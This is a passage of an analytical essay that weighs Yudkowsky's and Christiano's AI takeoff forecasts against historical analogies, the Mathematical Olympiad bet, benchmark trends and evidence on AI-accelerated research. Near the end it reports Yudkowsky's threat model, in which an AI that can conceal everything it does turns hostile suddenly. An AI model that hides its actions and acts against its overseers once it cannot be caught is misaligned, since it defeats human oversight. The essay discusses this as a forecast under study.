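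| The first reactor | A threshold for runaway growth | Unknown, because nobody has measured *k* for AI research | Many reactors, but one kind of physics |
| The first transatlantic flight | A leap in usefulness once the last weakness is gone | Partly, because people can do what an incomplete AI can't | A few, including the first intercontinental missile |
| Growth modes | Much faster growth, widely shared | Partly, because ideas still leak but the workers may be software | Two or three changes of pace |
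| AI Impacts' survey | Large jumps are uncommon | Probably, where developers are already pursuing what matters | 38 trends, some of them related |

A small number of cases limits a forecast even if everything else about the comparison is right. Suppose the next speed-up in economic growth comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones. With *n* past values, the next is equally likely to fall into any of the *n* + 1 gaps below, between and above them, and *n* − 1 of those gaps lie inside the past range. The chance that it falls within that range is therefore

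(*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1)

Hanson's range of 60 to 250 times comes from two speed-ups, so the chance that the next one falls within it is one in three. Counting the earlier change from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human populations raises the chance to one in two. Hanson also puts the chance that the series won't continue at one quarter to one half. If he is right, the figure based on two speed-ups falls to between 17 and 25 per cent. His history is a reason to take very fast growth seriously, but it can't support an estimate as narrow as a week to a month.

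Asking whether the opposite outcome would have counted against the argument exposes a different fault. The chimpanzee comparison passes this test because gradualists would certainly have mentioned it if humans had drawn ahead slowly. Hanson's series also passes, because if the world economy had always grown at one rate, he would have had no reason to forecast a new mode. Wilbur Wright's remark about flight fails, as does any claim of smooth progress by someone who chose the measure afterwards.

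### Whether Yudkowsky is consistent

Yudkowsky objects to calculating AI's future from biology, though when he was younger he used estimates of when computers would match the power of the brain. He gave this up because an AI doesn't have to use the brain's methods, and the hardware figures mean little if its methods are different. He has since criticised Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors", which use facts about brains and evolution to estimate the computing power that transformative AI would require. One anchor is the total computation that evolution performed in producing humans, estimated at about 10⁴¹ operations.

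Yet he constantly argues from human evolution. Alexander is sympathetic to reasoning about how AI works instead of trading comparisons, but thinks anyone committed to that approach should stop bringing up chimpanzees and humans.

Yudkowsky's best defence is that he uses evolution as a counterexample and not as a measure. In his replies to Christiano, he says he used historical observations in his 2013 paper to work out what "lower bound" they put on the return from improving minds. If someone claims that each improvement in intelligence must require far more resources than the last, a single lineage in which this didn't happen refutes the claim, though it doesn't show how common such lineages are. Cotra needs much more from biology, because a date for AI depends on how AI's use of computing power compares with evolution's.

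This answers the charge for most of the 2013 paper, but Yudkowsky doesn't always keep to it. Christiano argued that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that humans took 10,000 years, a very short time in evolution, to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI. He then used this to estimate a gap of a month, or possibly an hour, between mediocre and great AI. Alexander made the same kind of conversion openly, though he called it forced. He scaled the 500 million years since animals became common to the history of AI since 1955, so that the seven million years since the split from chimpanzees equal about one year. On that scale, 10,000 years is roughly half a day. The comparison doesn't yield either a month or an hour, and no one has shown that the two histories run on the same scale.

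Applying the lower bound to AI also requires assuming that engineers will get returns at least as high as natural selection did. Selection worked by changing genes, while engineers use different methods on different material, and by the reasoning of the Lucas critique, the returns might change along with the process. Yudkowsky expects engineers to do better because, unlike selection, they can plan. He may well be right, but we can't confirm that judgement from the hominid record.

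## How measured AI progress compares with the predictions

Yudkowsky and Christiano have also made forecasts about AI itself, which later events can test more directly than prehistory can. In September 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky spent much of a day on Discord looking for predictions on which the two men differed, but found few. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that both men expect steady growth, but Yudkowsky expects it to continue only until everyone suddenly dies, so their forecasts look the same until then.

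### What each man expected in 2021

In a conversation with Christiano a week earlier, Yudkowsky said he expected world output to grow by about 5 per cent a year until the end. Christiano applied his forecast of steadily rising usefulness to Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, guessing that its yearly income would quickly reach some level below $10 million and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two. They considered betting on whether its income would rise smoothly or in jumps, but they never agreed on a measure, because competition could hold income down even if the product improved, and programmers might adopt it slowly.

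Yudkowsky's most specific near-term forecast was that AI would take less and less time to go from first managing a narrow task to beating every human at it. He thought this had already happened faster in Go than in chess. Christiano also expected AI to go from the level of a decent human to that of the best human in years instead of decades, so their predictions hardly differed on this point.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed more clearly about what language models still lacked. Christiano thought developers could reach human-level AI mostly by making models like GPT-3 larger, perhaps with a different training objective. Yudkowsky expected them to need at least one major change in design first. Christiano then named some possible changes, and Yudkowsky called several of them major. Christiano pointed out that, by that standard, the field was already making more than one major change a year.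 A new design in a later model would therefore not settle the disagreement unless it improved results far more than a modest increase in computing power could.

They also named some signs that would favour one view over the other.

| Sign | Named by | Whose view it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on a single AI project passes $50 billion | Yudkowsky | Christiano's, weakly |
| A carmaker prepares to build a factory that can copy itself, including its chips and mining | Yudkowsky | Christiano's |
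| AI looks very capable but adds little economic value | Christiano | Yudkowsky's |
| The AI industry grows slowly | Christiano | Yudkowsky's |
| Performance breaks sharply above its trend with model size | Cotra and Christiano | Yudkowsky's |

Companies have since raised their spending on AI to hundreds of billions of dollars a year, which fits Christiano's expectations better than Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky had said in advance that his view did not rule out heavy spending, though he thought spending of $10 trillion would be perhaps twenty times more likely if Christiano was right.

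Yudkowsky expected some trends to break upward but couldn't say which, and he admitted that in 2015 he could not have picked Go. He therefore wanted to bet on a portfolio of trends. Christiano was willing if anyone could define what counted as a break, but nobody did. Without named trends or an agreed definition, individual surprises are hard to interpret. If people follow twenty benchmarks, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of breaking sharply upward in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Both men should expect a few striking cases, so the useful measure is the proportion of followed trends that break.

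### The Mathematical Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky found one disagreement they could put numbers on, which was whether an AI built before the contest could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in any year from 2022 to 2025. The IMO is a yearly contest in which outstanding school students attempt six very hard problems. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put the probability below 8 per cent and recorded Yudkowsky's as above 16 per cent. Christiano gave less than a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem.

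Yudkowsky and Christiano bet reputation instead of money. Yudkowsky thought an AI was twice as likely to win gold as Christiano did, so if one won, someone who had trusted them equally should then trust Yudkowsky twice as much. If no AI won, that person should trust Christiano about 1.1 times as much, because he had given that outcome a probability of 0.92 and Yudkowsky had given it 0.84. One commenter thought a factor of two was far too large, because neither man had spent much effort on the question. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much.

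In July 2025, Google and OpenAI announced that experimental language models had each solved five of the six International Math Olympiad problems, just enough for gold. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei as saying that the company's model worked under the contestants' rules, in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access. The terms of Christiano's bet with Yudkowsky left some doubt about whether the deadline was the contest or the end of the year. On Manifold's prediction-market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said he had meant an AI built before the contest. According to a comment on his original post, the market eventually paid out in Yudkowsky's favour, and Christiano confirmed the result.

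The gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) was weaker evidence of new abilities than it sounds. *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), by Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. He rated the five solved problems at 25 or below and the unsolved sixth at 50, a level that only two other problems had reached since 2000. AI had already solved harder problems than those five. A Google model solved one rated 30 in May 2025, and Google's AlphaProof, a specialised system for mathematical proofs, solved one rated 40 from the 2024 contest. The five solutions mainly showed that the models had become more reliable, since each model had one attempt and made no logical errors. The sixth problem was so hard that failing it ruled out only extremely rapid progress. In a year with the usual two hard problems, the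 same models might have missed gold.

Christiano had explained beforehand why the bet would be weak evidence about jumps. There was almost no trend to extrapolate, and automated proofs were a neglected subject of little economic importance, the kind of area where he thought sudden gains were possible. Even so, he wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent, because it would suggest that effort and engineering limit progress more than the steady growth of models does. That seems a large shift given his reservations, though he added that it would be smaller if the hardest problems remained unsolved, and in 2025 no system solved the hardest one.

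The result is better evidence about when transformative AI will arrive. Christiano had said that a gold medal might raise his probability of it arriving by 2040 from 25 to 40 per cent.

### How far AI has moved from its trends

Go is the best-known candidate for a jump in AI, and Christiano tried to measure the jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Before DeepMind took up the game, the best programs gained roughly 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. DeepMind's AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That gain would have taken 16 years at the old rate but took five, which put AlphaZero 11 years ahead. Part of the gain came from more hardware, and games between versions of the same program tend to exaggerate differences in rating, but Christiano's best guess was still a lead of about ten years, twice his first estimate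 that day.

AlphaGo's jump in Go performance was larger than any jump in the two AI trends that AI Impacts surveyed, though Christiano attributes it to the earlier neglect of Go. Yudkowsky suspected that people had chosen a measure after the fact to make the progress look predictable, but Christiano's graph of the earlier trend dated from 2014, before AlphaGo.

Recent progress on broad measures has been much closer to trend. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI scored GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150 and, in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), scored OpenAI's September 2026 model at 167. At Epoch's two estimates of the recent trend, 15 and 14 points a year, a 17-point gain takes 13.6 and 14.6 months respectively. The actual gain took just under 13 months, which put Astra about three to seven weeks ahead of trend. One point is worth about three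 and a half weeks, so rounding the scores to whole numbers could account for much of the difference. Developers released other models in between, so the comparison could miss a jump followed by a pause, but by September 2026 the best score was close to the trend.

An on-trend year is only slight evidence for Christiano's view, because Yudkowsky also expects smooth progress most of the time. Suppose the chance of such a year is 90 per cent on Christiano's view and 80 per cent on Yudkowsky's. One such year then multiplies the odds in Christiano's favour by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and five in a row multiply them by about 1.8.

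A smooth index can also hide sudden changes in what AI can do. In the discussion that followed the 2021 debate, Matthew Barnett pointed out that the GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend in predicting text. The writer Gwern replied that nobody could have told from those scores when a model would go from a toy to something useful. Christiano answered that anyone who disliked such benchmarks could name another measure, such as income or the number of jobs AI does, and he would predict gradual progress on that too. That is a fair challenge, but it doesn't help someone who fears an ability that nobody is measuring yet.

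In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, or by about 15 points a year instead of 8. By September 2026 the difference had added up to around 17 points, more than two years of progress at the old rate. No single model produced that gain, so it was a change of rate and not a jump. The change does not clearly favour either Christiano's or Yudkowsky's predictions, since Christiano expects growth to accelerate and Yudkowsky said in 2021 that AI's climb past human players was getting steeper.

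Progress on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, looks much more abrupt. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, people can solve all the puzzles, and the best AI score when it appeared in March 2026 was 0.50 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent in July and GPT-6 Astra 62.7 per cent in September. Astra got that score with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. It scored 99.9 per cent on the same day with a harness that used memory features designed by OpenAI.

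Nobody can express this rise in years of earlier progress, because the test had no earlier trend. Scores near zero are also misleading. Christiano noted in 2021 that results on hard problems stay flat for a while and then climb, so forecasters should use problems of varied difficulty. Forecasters can also allow for this by converting each score *p* into log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which spreads out the scores near 0 and 100 per cent.

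| Date | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 0.50% | −5.3 |
| July 2026 | 30.16% | −0.8 |
| September 2026 | 62.7% | 0.5 |

The log-odds rose by 4.5 in about four months and by 1.4 in the next six weeks, a fast but steady rise of roughly one unit a month. However, three points can't establish a trend, and Yudkowsky objects to choosing the scale after seeing the results, as was done here. He predicted that even if AI ended the world, someone could draw a smooth curve through the events afterwards.

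Cybersecurity is a better candidate for a real break because there was already a trend to compare with. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that two models had substantially exceeded its trends. This is evidence for Yudkowsky's expectation that some trends will break upward. But as in AI Impacts' survey, a couple of results are too few to tell a one-time jump from a change in the rate of progress.

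METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, judged by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and it could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least that level. Suppose the horizon doubles every four months, roughly the rate in several recent estimates, and the next model is expected to reach 40 hours. A model that reached 400 hours would be more than a year ahead of trend, since a tenfold gain takes 3.3 doublings. Either model would complete nearly all of METR's current tasks, so the results could hardly distinguish a normal advance from a huge jump. Longer tasks would solve the problem, but skilled people would first have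 to spend days or weeks completing each one.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Most of these measures track what AI can do, not whether it is speeding up its own development, and that speedup is central to both men's forecasts. Christiano looks for the point at which AI makes the whole field, people and machines together, progress twice as fast. He counts only the actual gain after all the usual delays, so an AI that halved the time needed to write a paper wouldn't qualify if other delays still kept the field from progressing twice as fast.

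Christiano described what might happen in an extreme case where AI can fully replace researchers but has had little effect on the rest of the economy. AI output doubles once a year while people do the research. After AI takes over, the next doubling takes six months, the one after that three, and so on. As with Yudkowsky's chip engineers, these times add up to a finite total, in this case 12 months, so even this continuous process would end within about a year unless physical limits slowed it. Christiano thinks this case is unlikely because people and AI working together should outperform AI alone and speed up research earlier.

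By autumn 2026 there was no good evidence that AI had reached this stage. In September, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) judged that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration on their own. The same month, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's tests, that it had found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. Anthropic was assessing its own work. A smaller effect would also matter, since if AI made research 50 per cent faster, a year's progress would take eight months without meeting Christiano's mark.

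These findings don't show how suddenly the feedback would take hold. Christiano proposed asking how long an AI would need to improve itself far beyond human level without help, and he guessed that this time might halve every year. Going from two years to two hours takes about 13 halvings, or 13 years, so an AI that needed two years would finish about 11 years before anyone could build one that needed two hours. Yudkowsky agreed that the slower AI would come first, but did not agree that it would come more than two years earlier.

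Cotra traced the disagreement to how long the first AI able to complete the process would take. Nobody in the conversation thought GPT-3 could complete it, however long it ran. Yudkowsky expects the time needed to fall from infinite to quite short, whereas Christiano expects it to fall to something long and then shrink. Weak feedback today is compatible with either view, just as a low reading from a nuclear pile is little help in predicting its behaviour above the threshold unless someone also knows how close the threshold is.

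### Predictions about a later stage

Christiano's main forecast, that world output will double in four years before it doubles in one, remains untested because growth has not sped up enough. In the comments on the Olympiad bet, he also gave a 25 per cent chance that automation would cause a milder speed-up, with real growth above 10 per cent a year for four consecutive years before 2045. Four years at 10 per cent would raise output by only 46 per cent, so this could happen without output coming close to doubling in four years.

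Christiano also listed things he did not expect before the four-year doubling, including factories that build other factories in under two years, AI that passes a demanding Turing test (in which capable judges try hard to tell it from a person) without being economically valuable, and automated researchers that could do the machine-learning experiments of 2020 without human input. The prediction about automated researchers is the closest to being tested. The systems that Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues studied in 2026 partly met that description, but people had chosen their problems and benchmarks. If such systems become fully independent while the economy grows at its usual rate, that part of Christiano's forecast will have been wrong.

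Yudkowsky's main forecasts are harder to test in time. He thinks the decisive system could be an odd prototype, so smooth growth in the rest of the industry wouldn't count against him. He also expects that an AI able to conceal only 95 per cent of what it is doing would take no hostile action, because it would get caught, but one able to conceal everything would act. Gradual improvement in concealment could then produce a sudden change in behaviour, with no smaller attacks beforehand to record.

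This made it hard for them to design bets, because Christiano could win years in advance while Yudkowsky might have to wait for the catastrophe. Yudkowsky suggested that in some scenarios Christiano could declare him right six months before the end, which would be slightly useful, and Christiano replied that he cared a lot about those six months.
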